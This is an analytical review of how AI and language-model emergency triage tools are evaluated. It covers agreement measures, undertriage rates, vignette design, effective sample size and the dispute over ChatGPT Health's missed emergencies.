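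Twomey, Wallis and colleagues (2010) commented on van der Wulp and van Stel's measure in a letter. Twomey's thesis describes problems that affect every kind of kappa. The score depends on the number of triage levels and the mix of patients, and a single number can hide large differences between levels. She recommends plotting the ratings as well as reporting a coefficient.

A full cost matrix, in which each possible error has its own cost, avoids the problem of direction. These costs are invented:

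| Reference level | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With 100 patients at each level, the lenient tool's errors total 500 penalty points and the cautious tool's total 40. With the more realistic mix, the totals are 170 and 58, so the cautious tool still does better, even though its weighted kappa was far lower.

A five-level scale needs 20 penalties, one for each pairing of a correct level with a wrong one. The total penalty depends on the mix of patients, so researchers can use it to compare two tools only on the same cases. They can let readers choose the penalties by publishing the number of patients in every cell of the table. A simpler option is to report results for the most important boundary alone, as *An interrater reliability study on the Gothenburg obstetric triage system* does for the boundary between unstable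 and stable patients.

### SAFE-Triage and 10,030 admitted patients

SAFE-Triage, an evaluation by Heerschap and colleagues, shows how much the choice of measure matters. The better tool was GPT-5.2 with a structured prompt. The weaker one used a statistical model to assign the ESI level and a language model only to write the text. The reference standard was the level a triage nurse had recorded, which was level 1 for 1,185 patients, level 2 for 4,872, level 3 for 3,930 and level 4 or 5 for only 43.

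The last column of the table gives the results of a rule that assigns every patient to level 2. Those results, and some of the figures for the two tools, are calculated from the published counts and rates.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Statistical model | Everyone level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 57.5% | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| Accuracy within one level | 99.0% | 91.5% | 99.6% |
| Exact or one level too urgent | 86.1% | 67.2% | 87.8% |
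| Overtriage, of all visits | 29.5% | 27.4% | 39.6% |
| Undertriage, of all visits | 13.1% | 29.8% | 11.8% |
| Severe undertriage, of all visits | 0.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Undertriage, of level-1 patients | 67.1% | 85.1% | 100% |
| Rated 3 or lower, of level-1 and level-2 patients | 8.7% | 41.2% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 scores slightly lower on "acceptable accuracy" than a rule that assigns every patient level 2. The rule scores well because nearly 88% of these patients were level 2 or 3, and the measure accepts level 2 for both. Weighted kappa is useful here because it gives a score of zero to any rule that assigns every patient the same level. The published rates imply a quadratic weighted kappa of about 0.38 for GPT-5.2.

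The rule is a fair test of how much GPT-5.2 adds at the boundary between levels 2 and 3, though it would be useless in a crowded department, as would calling every South Korean patient urgent. Compared with the rule, the model keeps roughly 1,350 level-3 patients out of the urgent group and wrongly removes about 530 patients at levels 1 and 2. At this boundary, the model is better than the rule only if wrongly removing one of those patients is less than about 2.5 times as bad as rating a level-3 patient too high.

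GPT-5.2 is clearly better than the statistical model. Its overall undertriage rate is less than half as high, and the gap is wider among the most urgent patients, where it moved about one-fifth as many to level 3 or lower. The statistical model did worse even though the researchers had fitted it to the same 10,030 visits, which gave it an advantage.

In another test, the researchers replaced each patient's main complaint with a standard primary care code, which is broader than the original wording. GPT-5.2's exact accuracy rose from 57.5% to 60.1% because it made far fewer overtriage errors. But its undertriage rate doubled, from 13.1% to 27.6%, so a developer who relied on accuracy alone would have chosen the more dangerous version.

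Undertriage rates also varied by complaint. GPT-5.2 undertriaged 26.3% of the 551 patients with acute neurological complaints such as seizures, slurred speech or weakness on one side, compared with 14.2% of the 627 with injuries. This is partly because more of the neurological patients were at levels 1 and 2, where undertriage is easier.

Every patient in the study was later admitted to hospital, so the results do not show whether the tool can recognise people who could safely stay at home, which is the main task of a patient-facing tool.

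### Whether level 2 is good enough for a level-1 patient

GPT-5.2 assigned nearly all of the level-1 patients it undertriaged to level 2. In a hospital, this usually means a short delay. Twomey lists four five-level scales with time limits, which allow a level-2 patient to wait 10 to 20 minutes but require a level-1 patient to be seen immediately.

Heerschap and colleagues excluded people who appeared to have bypassed normal triage because they needed resuscitation, had severe bleeding or needed emergency help with their airway. The study therefore left out many patients for whom a delay of a few minutes can be fatal, such as those who cannot breathe.

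The patients nurses assigned to level 1 were still much sicker as a group. In an analysis of 10,000 of the visits, 51% of level-1 patients died or went to intensive care, compared with 22% at level 2 and 8% at level 3. Some of this gap may reflect the care that followed a high triage level. The other 49% of level-1 patients went to an ordinary ward and survived, so a ten-minute wait might not have harmed many of them.

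Two of the study's written cases suggest that in some of these errors the model recognized the danger but chose a different level from the nurses. One was a man in his sixties with back pain, leg weakness and loss of bowel control, and the other was a woman in her twenties with fever, headache and a stiff neck. The nurses had put both in level 1. GPT-5.2 gave level 2 in all 20 runs, and named a serious spinal cause for the man and meningitis for the woman. Level 1 requires an immediate lifesaving intervention, and neither description mentions one, so level 2 may be the better answer on the information the model had. The nurses could also see the patients and their vital signs.

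For a clinician-facing tool, the more worrying errors are therefore the 507 cases in which GPT-5.2 rated a level-2 patient as level 3. These make up only 39% of its undertriage, but the patients may have to wait for hours. For patients at home, the difference between levels 1 and 2 matters more. The two most urgent kinds of advice in the study are to call an ambulance and to seek emergency care, and a patient told to seek emergency care may drive to hospital or wait for a lift. A tool that almost never assigns level 1, as happened in a test called EQUITRIAGE, would also be little help to a nurse deciding which of several level-2 patients to see first.

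### Seven models in Greece and 16 in Germany

The largest comparison, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), covers 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki between June 2024 and July 2025. Seven models received each patient's age and symptoms, along with any vital signs and level of consciousness that staff had recorded. Each model was given a single prompt to assign an ESI level, choose a referral clinic and predict whether the patient would be admitted. The reference standard was the ESI level that one of 25 emergency physicians assigned during the visit.

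| Model | Quadratic weighted kappa | Exact agreement | Average error towards urgency, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | 0.15 |

DeepSeek and Gemini have almost the same kappa, but DeepSeek matched the physicians far more often. Gemini must have made more small errors and fewer large ones. Neither figure shows which of the two missed more emergencies, and the study doesn't report undertriage rates for each ESI level. (The paper's abstract gives Claude Sonnet 4 the same kappa as DeepSeek, but its detailed results and a direct comparison on matched patients both put Claude lower.)

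The average error can also mislead, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5 Instant had the average error closest to zero, slightly on the side of urgency, but when it predicted admissions, it identified fewer than 25% of the patients whom the physicians admitted. Claude Sonnet 4 identified about 75% of them and correctly predicted no admission for about 76% of the others.

The models were better at identifying which part of the body was affected than how ill the patient was. Claude Sonnet 4's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.87 for referrals to ophthalmology and 0.19 for referrals to the shock room, where the hospital treats its most critical patients. Claude referred many of the shock-room patients to internal medicine instead.

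DeepSeek's lead is partly due to the researchers excluding invalid answers, which were in the wrong format or named a clinic that didn't exist. This removed 9.6% of DeepSeek's visits but only 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's. If each invalid answer counted as wrong, DeepSeek's exact agreement would fall to about 54%, which would still be the highest of the seven models. But a nurse using it would get no usable answer for almost one patient in ten.

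The prompt may affect a model's agreement with nurses more than the choice of model does. In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested models on the records of all 16,107 adults who walked into a German university emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. The records contained vital signs and standard complaint categories. Quadratic weighted kappa against the nurses' ESI levels ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Agreement reached the top of that range, close to what other studies report between human raters, only when the prompt led the model through the decision step by step.

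The German scores are not directly comparable with the Greek ones because the patients, the information and the people who set the reference levels all differed. The Greek prompt also had no step-by-step structure and required three answers at once.

Benning and colleagues also asked the models whether each patient belonged in the emergency department or in an urgent care practice. This is closer to what someone at home would ask, and every model did poorly, with a kappa of 0.30 or less. Most models were overconfident, and the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from about 10 to 36 percentage points. Repeated runs gave substantially different answers in 23% of cases.

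### What the records leave out

Staff wrote these records after seeing and questioning the patients, and they chose the relevant details and put them in medical terms. A person at home may type that they "feel funny" and mention a numb arm only if asked. Heerschap and colleagues acknowledge that the notes they used may include a physician's interpretation from after the first assessment. Such notes make the task easier than the patient's own words would.

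A language model also gets only what someone wrote down. *A Method for Reviewing the Accuracy and Reliability of a Five-Level Triage Process* found that reviewers at a Canadian hospital couldn't assign a triage level to between 20% and 65% of charts, depending on the complaint, because the charts contained too little information. When a model disagrees with the nurse on such a visit, it may be making the best judgement possible from an incomplete chart, and the nurse's level may be wrong.

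Missing entries can also reveal the correct answer. In Thessaloniki, staff mostly skipped vital signs for patients who were clearly not urgent, so the models may have used a blank field as a sign that a physician was not worried. When someone writes from home, a missing vital sign means only that the person didn't measure it. The statistical model in SAFE-Triage treated every symptom missing from the notes as absent, although a nurse may not have asked about it.

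All three studies leave out some patients. The German study covered only people who walked in. SAFE-Triage excluded children, patients who went straight to resuscitation and anyone whose history had 80 words or fewer. That length cutoff may have removed people too ill or confused to describe what had happened. None of the studies includes people who stayed at home, rightly or wrongly.

A tool also can't question a past patient. If the notes for a patient with a fever and a headache don't mention a stiff neck, the test can't show whether the tool would have asked about one, and the answer may decide the triage level.

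## What written test cases can and cannot show

Hospital records contain only what staff asked and wrote down. For more control, researchers can write their own patient cases, called vignettes. A vignette gives every nurse or language model the same information, so differences between their answers can't come from differences between patients. It can describe an emergency that occurs once a year at a hospital, and researchers can change one detail, such as the patient's age, to see whether the answer changes.

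A vignette also comes with a correct answer. *FRENCH versus ESI*, a comparison of two triage scales, points out that a real patient does not. Researchers watching nurses at work can therefore measure only how well the nurses agree. Henning, Lydersen and Døllner (2016), in *A reliability study of the rapid emergency triage and treatment system*, used both methods at a Norwegian children's emergency department. Pairs of nurses independently triaged 200 real children, and 19 nurses triaged 20 fictional ones twice, nine months apart. The second test was possible because the fictional children's conditions, unlike those of real children, stayed the same.

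The drawback is that a score on vignettes may say little about how a tool will do with patients.

### From nurse training to chatbots

Vignettes began as teaching material. Version 4 of the ESI handbook has 30 practice cases with answers, which Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues gave to 69 trained triage nurses at four Swiss hospitals (*Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 2015). Of the nurses' ratings, 59.6% matched the handbook, 26.8% were undertriage and 13.6% were overtriage. For level-1 cases, the most urgent, 57.2% of ratings were undertriage. Only one of the 69 nurses gave the right level to a patient with chronic lung disease, shortness of breath and a fever.

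The 68 nurses would probably not all have underestimated that patient's urgency at the bedside, where they could have watched the patient breathe. Jordi and colleagues themselves doubt that written cases are the best way to judge a nurse's triage skills. A language model that beats these nurses on the handbook cases may be better at assessing written cases without being better at triaging real patients.

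Symptom checkers are apps and websites that ask people about their symptoms and suggest a diagnosis or a level of care. *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to audit them with vignettes. It tested 23 symptom checkers, not all of which gave triage advice, on 45 vignettes: 15 that needed emergency care, 15 that needed a non-urgent visit and 15 that people could treat themselves. The triage advice was right in 57% of evaluations overall, 80% of those for emergencies and 33% of those for self-care cases. Most of the tools tended to give cautious advice.

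Five years later, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues ran the same 45 vignettes through 22 apps (*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, 2022). Median accuracy fell only slightly, from 59.1% to 55.8%, but errors shifted toward undertriage. Among apps that could recommend all three levels of care, the 2015 group made 2.8 overtriage errors for every undertriage error and missed 21% of emergencies. The 2020 group made almost as many undertriage errors as overtriage errors and missed more than 40% of emergencies. Both groups were tested on the same vignettes, so harder cases can't explain the change.

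Researchers have since used the 2015 vignettes to test language models too, according to *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*. Other recent tests, including the one of ChatGPT Health, apply the same basic method to new cases.

### Who wrote the cases

Semigran and colleagues took their cases from textbooks and other medical sources. Textbook authors pick details that point to a known diagnosis, while patients describe their symptoms without knowing which details matter. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) adds that clinicians usually write vignettes when they already know the diagnosis and the test results.

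Starting from patients' own questions helps, but researchers still have to decide which ones to keep. For *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), a test of respiratory advice, Xiao, Liao and colleagues collected 228 candidate questions, many from public patient forums, and kept 150. The questions they dropped included 12 that gave too little information and 10 for which they couldn't establish a stable correct answer. These exclusions are sensible for fair marking, but people at home ask questions like these, and a model may well do worse on them.

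Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, tried to measure how much the source of the cases matters. They took 45 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, using quotas to match the mix of complaints that people enter into symptom checkers. They corrected little beyond spelling and units, and two physicians set the correct triage level for each post. Laypeople, symptom checkers and language models all did better on the posts than on the 2015 vignettes, with odds of a correct answer 1.5 to 2 times as high. A larger share of their errors on the posts were overtriage, and the ranking of the best tools changed.

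This doesn't mean patients' wording is easier to triage, because the two sets also differ in their complaints and the researchers excluded posts with too little detail. The change in ranking matters more to a hospital choosing between tools, because the best tool on textbook cases may not be the best one for its patients.

### How many of the cases are emergencies

Overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of cases. In a 2015 audit of symptom checkers, iTriage told every user to seek emergency care. That advice was right for 15 of the 45 vignettes, or 33%, which was also the lowest triage score of any tool in the audit.

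For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 vignettes about urinary and genital complaints, such as a twisted testicle or an inability to pass urine. Half of them needed immediate emergency care, and the published rates imply that 14 of the others needed a routine appointment and 11 could stay at home. A tool that always answered "go now" would score 50% on this test and miss no emergencies. In an app where 2% of users have an emergency, the same tool would be right 2% of the time.

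Cai and colleagues submitted each vignette three times, in Chinese, to six models on August 15, 2026. Average accuracy was 89.1%, ranging from 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 94.0% for Qwen 3.8-MAX, though no difference between any two models was statistically significant. Qwen, DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Ant Afu, a Chinese health assistant, recognised the emergency cases every time, while Kimi 3.0 did so 98.7% of the time and Claude 93.3%. Each model sent the patient to the emergency department in at most 4% of its answers to the other cases, so none was simply sending everyone there.

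Most of the mistakes were confusions between a routine appointment and staying at home. Claude's answers to non-emergencies were correct 68% of the time. If only 2% of cases were emergencies and both models performed the same on each kind of case as they did here, Claude's accuracy would fall from 80.7% to about 68.5%, while Qwen's would fall only to about 88%. The gap between them would grow from 13 percentage points to nearly 20.

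The test also included only 25 emergencies, so a model that caught all of them could still have a true miss rate of up to about 11%, at one-sided 95% confidence. A correct triage level did not guarantee safe advice either. Urologists found dangerous errors, which include unsafe self-treatment, in 3.1% of the answers they reviewed.

Xiao and colleagues' respiratory test has a different mix of risk levels, with a third of its 150 questions high-risk, meaning that the person should call an ambulance or go to the emergency department at once. The table shows undertriage from the first time the researchers asked each question, in July 2026.

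| Model | Undertriage, all 150 questions | Undertriage, 50 high-risk questions | No acceptable recommendation, 50 high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16.0% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22.0% | 38.0% |

Undertriage was well over 1.5 times as common among the high-risk questions as in the whole set, which includes questions where staying home is the correct answer and undertriage is impossible. If high-risk questions made up 2% of the set instead of a third, ChatGPT's overall undertriage rate would fall from 4.7% to about 3.1%, but it would still undertriage 8% of the high-risk questions.

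The last column may be more reliable, because the published counts for high-risk questions are inconsistent. Overtriage is impossible at the top level, so an answer that was neither acceptable nor undertriage must have contained no clear recommendation. By that reasoning, four of ChatGPT's answers to high-risk questions had no clear recommendation, but the researchers recorded only two such answers among all 150. Some of the four were probably undertriage. The sample is also small, so even if ChatGPT missed only four of the 50, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

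A sample with a realistic mix of cases contains few emergencies. Kopka and colleagues' quotas for their 45 Reddit posts allowed one case each of chest pain and headache. A better approach is to include extra emergencies and then weight the results. Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, using a year of contacts from Germany's medical on-call service. They sampled 50,000 of 3.2 million assessments, grouped similar ones by computer and produced one vignette for each of 514 groups. They kept small groups if every patient in them was an emergency.

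Each vignette has a weight equal to the size of its group. If a tool misjudges a vignette that represents 400 of the 50,000 assessments, the error would affect about 0.8% of contacts, or some 25,600 a year. A tester can therefore examine rare emergencies closely without exaggerating how common they are.

The weights apply only to people who contact that service, which is meant for problems that seem urgent but not immediately life-threatening. Clinicians still have to review the vignettes. Because the method favours detailed cases, the vignettes contain on average 4.3 more answers to triage questions than the real assessments behind them, so a tool would have more information than it usually gets from a patient.

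### Wording, memory and forced answers

A vignette's wording alone can make triage easier. One of the 2015 cases describes a woman with lung disease who has "worsening dyspnea" and "green, purulent sputum". A patient would be more likely to write that she can't catch her breath and is coughing up green stuff. Another describes a man with a swollen eye who "denies any history of trauma, crusting, or change in vision". Someone has already asked him the right questions and recorded that he answered no, whereas a person typing at home would probably not mention any of these things.

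More natural wording can make a model more or less cautious, depending on the case. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared the two styles and found that patients' language moved errors towards undertriage in cases with few details, but towards more urgent care in cases with objective signs of illness.

A model's training data may also include the test cases. The 2015 vignettes and their answers have been public for more than a decade, and the ESI handbook prints its practice cases with the correct levels. A model trained on that text could repeat an answer without being able to judge a new patient. Reddit posts carry a similar risk, because doctors' replies appear beneath them. It is unclear how much this raises triage scores. Testers can check by writing new cases of similar difficulty and keeping them private, since a model that has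 memorised the public cases should do worse on the new ones.

The answer format also matters. A central question in the dispute over ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies is whether it was fair to make the tool choose one of four letters.

### Sixteen versions of one case

The ChatGPT Health test produced 960 answers from only 60 vignettes. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 16 versions of each, changing details such as whether a relative played down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* points out that only four of the 60 had emergency care as their single correct answer. The 64 answers behind the headline result on missed emergencies therefore came from four vignettes.

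Sixteen versions of one case provide less information than 16 different cases because the answers tend to go together. If a model recognises a stroke in one version, it will probably recognise it in the others, and if it doesn't know that a symptom is dangerous, it may miss all 16. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

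Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number of versions of each case, and r is the correlation between answers to versions of the same case. The effective sample size is n when r is 0, but only the number of cases, n/m, when r is 1, because the extra versions then add no information.

Suppose a tester writes 20 emergencies in 16 versions each and a tool gets all 320 answers right. The last column shows roughly how high the tool's true miss rate could still be, at one-sided 95% confidence.

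| Correlation (r) | Effective sample size | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 80 | 3.7% |
| 0.6 | 32 | 8.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

A developer who treats the answers as independent would report a miss rate below 1%, when it could be nearly 14%. The tester can't tell from the results which row applies, because r is estimated from the pattern of mistakes and the tool made none. The cautious choice is to assume that r is 1.

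Writing more versions of each case hardly increases the effective sample size. With r at 0.6, going from 16 versions to 100 raises the number of answers from 320 to 2,000 but raises the effective sample size only from 32 to 33. Adding 20 new emergencies with 16 versions each would double the effective sample size from 32 to 64.

Cai and colleagues' urology test shows the effect in real data. Six models each answered every vignette three times, which produced 18 answers per vignette and 900 in total. The researchers resampled whole vignettes instead of single answers and got a 95% confidence interval for overall accuracy of 83.0% to 94.4%. Treating the 900 answers as independent would have given an interval of about 87.1% to 91.1%. The wider interval is roughly what 110 independent answers would give.

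Comparing versions of the same case is still the right way to find out whether a particular detail changes the advice. Both answers are about the same patient, so differences between illnesses don't obscure the effect. But four cases can't establish that a relative's reassurance has the same effect in every illness.

Running the identical text several times tests whether two people who typed the same words would get the same advice. In the urology test, the share of vignettes that got the same triage level on all three runs ranged from 78% for Claude to 96% for Ant Afu. Claude missed an emergency in 5 of 75 answers (6.7%), and all five misses came from three of the 25 emergencies. It got the other four of its nine answers to those three cases right, so whether a patient got the right advice would have depended on chance. A single run of each vignette could have shown anywhere from zero to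 three misses.

Consistency isn't evidence of correctness. Xiao and colleagues asked each respiratory question twice, several days apart, and judged that the two answers would lead a patient to do the same thing for 94.0% of ChatGPT's pairs, 89.3% of Gemini's and 84.7% of Grok's. A pair counted as consistent even if both answers were unsafe. The researchers used the public websites and couldn't see whether the companies had changed the products between rounds, so such changes may explain some of the variation.

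### When people describe the case themselves

In most vignette tests, the model gets one message and must answer it. If a model in the respiratory test asked for more information, Xiao and colleagues marked that first response and ended the conversation. A tool that sensibly asks whether a headache came on suddenly may therefore score worse than one that guesses.

Asking questions is a large part of a doctor's work. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis. The paper uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a vague or played-down worry and a description that a clinician can use. Most vignettes already provide the usable description.

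The best evidence on what happens before that point is a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios for the trial. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) says they ranged from a young man with a severe headache after a night out to a new mother who was constantly breathless. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 members of the British public to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves to calling an ambulance.

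The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. These are the main results from the publisher's release, in Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action at least as often as the people using a model, and it was better at naming conditions. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the control group named conditions correctly more than 40% of the time, and The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* gives the rate as 47%.

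When people used the models, accuracy in choosing the right action, which is the triage result, fell by about 12 percentage points. News reports concentrated on the 60-point drop in naming conditions. But even on their own, given the full scenario, the models chose the wrong action in 44% of cases. Llama 3 alone named a relevant condition 99.2% of the time but chose the right action only 48.8% of the time. Poor communication was therefore the main problem for diagnosis, while the models' own errors were at least as important for triage. The action figures also combine undertriage and overtriage, so they don't show in how many emergencies people would have stayed at home.

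GPT-4o's results show roughly where correct diagnoses were lost. On its own, the model named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases. In conversations with participants, it did so in 65.7%, according to VentureBeat's *Just add humans*. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers in at most 34.5% of cases. The rate fell about 29 percentage points before the model made its suggestions and at least 31 points afterwards.

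The first loss occurred partly because people left out details. One participant whose scenario described gallstones told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway, but did not say where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to come from users, though the researchers read only 30 of the conversations closely.

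The models also treated similar messages very differently. Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. One wrote that it was the "worst headache ever" and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. The second participant had left out the sudden start, which is one of the main warning signs of a bleed. That may explain the different advice, although the senior author, Adam Mahdi, says that nobody knows why such subtle changes had so large an effect. A severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent care even without a sudden start, and a triage nurse would have asked how quickly it began.

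The second loss happened after the model replied. According to The Decoder, the models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, of which participants kept 1.33, and only about a third of those were correct. Useful and misleading suggestions often appeared side by side, and people without medical training had trouble telling them apart. The researchers also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients got better results than the real participants and behaved differently, so they are a poor substitute for people in a safety test.

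The trial has its own limits. Participants acted out an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. They also used the models through a research interface, without the instructions that a product like ChatGPT adds. The models date from 2024, and none of them reasoned before answering. OpenAI told reporters that its current models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question, which should reduce the first loss but may do little about the second. The 34.5% therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate for today's chatbots. The more lasting result is that the models' scores when tested alone predicted almost nothing about how well people would do with them.

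### Designing a sound vignette study

Kopka and Feufel's guideline, called SCARF, is a checklist for vignette studies of symptom checkers and language models. Its main requirements are:

- **Purpose:** Researchers state which decision the tool is for and who will use it, then sample real cases from that population.
- **Correct levels:** Two panels of physicians rate every case independently and discuss disagreements until they reach consensus.
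- **Entering the cases:** At least two people enter each case under fixed instructions. If the tool asks about something the case doesn't mention, they answer "not sure".
- **Results:** Researchers report accuracy at each triage level, the share of advice that was safe, and the tendency to overtriage.
- **Next steps:** Tools that do well go on to a study with users, and then to a clinical trial with patients.

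The rule on entering cases matters because testers otherwise decide for themselves how to handle questions the vignette doesn't answer. Clinicians tend to draw on their medical knowledge, while laypeople guess or ignore the question. *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* therefore recommends that testers check their entries against the vignette whenever their results differ.

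Some of SCARF's other rules suit average accuracy better than safety. It recommends at least 45 vignettes. If a third of those were urgent, the set would include only 15 emergencies, far fewer than the 59 needed to show a miss rate below 5%. It also advises removing cases on which better tools tend to do worse. This is a standard way to improve an exam, but it could remove an unusual emergency that good models get wrong. And when testers get different advice for the same case, SCARF counts the most common answer. A chatbot that told one in three testers entering the same stroke case to stay at home would get full marks for that case. For emergencies, it is safer to report every miss. Kopka and Feufel list variable answers and unusual illnesses among the problems their framework leaves open.

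Tests of language models should also include some new, unpublished cases and report the score of a tool that always outputs "go now". Confidence intervals should treat each case, rather than each answer, as the unit. Researchers can test whether a model asks the right questions by opening with a short message in a patient's words and keeping the other facts on a separate sheet, with the tester revealing each fact only when the model asks for it. For a patient with a sudden headache, the opening message would mention only the headache, and the model would have to ask how quickly it started.

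## The dispute over ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies

In February 2026, Nature Medicine published a vignette test in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Health failed to send 52% of emergencies to hospital. Critics replied that the test limited the tool to single-letter answers and did not let it ask questions, and OpenAI called the result misleading. The 52% figure is a correct count of the answers in the study, but it comes from only two illnesses, so it is weak evidence of how often the tool misses emergencies in general.

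### The test

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote their 60 vignettes as two versions of each of 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. One version gave only symptoms, and the other added measurements and test results. The 16 variants of each vignette differed in four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether someone had wrongly reassured or alarmed the patient, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made care hard to reach. Five members of the team collected the 960 responses through the website between January 9 and 11, starting two days after launch. At the time, ChatGPT Health ran on a reasoning version of GPT-5-mini.

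One researcher compiled 85 guideline citations from 58 professional bodies. Three physicians on the team then independently assigned the correct triage levels to the vignettes, with very high agreement (a kappa of 0.90). Half of the vignettes had one correct level on the A-to-D home scale, and the other half had two acceptable adjacent levels.

The prompt restricted the tool to the information in the message. The tool had to choose one letter, explain its answer in at most 150 words and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question. The symptom-only prompt also included a question about what "these results" might mean, although it contained no results.

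These are the results for the vignettes with one correct level:

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | Not possible | 64.8% |
| B, doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C, doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D, emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | Not possible |

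The tool did worst at the two ends of the scale, where it tended to choose a level nearer the middle. It told most of the overtriaged level-A patients to book an appointment and none to go to the emergency department. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it sent no patient without an emergency to the emergency department, but it recommended going there in 35 of the 160 level-C responses. Overall, it recommended the emergency department in 31 of 64 responses to emergencies and in at most 36 of 416 responses to the other clear cases. Its sensitivity was therefore 48% and its specificity at least 91%, which is a poor balance if missed emergencies are much worse than false alarms.

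### Where the 52% comes from

The 64 emergency responses came from two scenarios: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. In all 33 misses, the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In their supplement, Ramaswamy and colleagues list the misses by scenario, along with the results for four textbook emergencies that they tested separately:

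| Scenario | Missed, symptoms only | Missed, fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The asthma patient is 36, has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the fuller version, the patient's blood oxygen is 93% to 94%, and they can breathe out at 62% of their personal best speed. Carbon dioxide in the blood is slightly raised, which can mean a patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health flagged the carbon dioxide level as a warning sign but gave more weight to the patient's ability to speak in full sentences.

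The patient with ketoacidosis is 23, has type 1 diabetes, and is very thirsty and slightly nauseated. The tool recommended the emergency department every time it was given only the symptoms. When it was also given laboratory results that confirmed the diagnosis, it missed the emergency 5 out of 16 times, and its explanations described some of the results as reassuring. Four of those five misses were for Black patients. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 28% of the time. The study found no significant effect of race overall, but it was too small to rule one out.

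If the four textbook emergencies are included, the tool missed 33 of 192, or 17%. The researchers tested those four on January 27, more than two weeks after the main test, and OpenAI may have changed the product in between.

How often the tool misses emergencies among real users depends on how common each kind of emergency is. The 52% and 17% figures depend on which cases the researchers chose, so neither estimates that rate. If 5 of every 100 emergencies among users were asthma attacks like this one, 2 were early ketoacidosis, and the other 93 were as easy to recognise as the textbook cases, the tool would miss about 5 of the 100. If 40 were asthma attacks like this one, it would miss at least 35. Nobody knows the real mix, and the six scenarios don't include a heart attack, sepsis or an overdose.

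The result of 0 misses in 128 is also less reassuring than it looks, because if we cautiously count the 128 as four cases, the miss rate could be as high as 53% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit).

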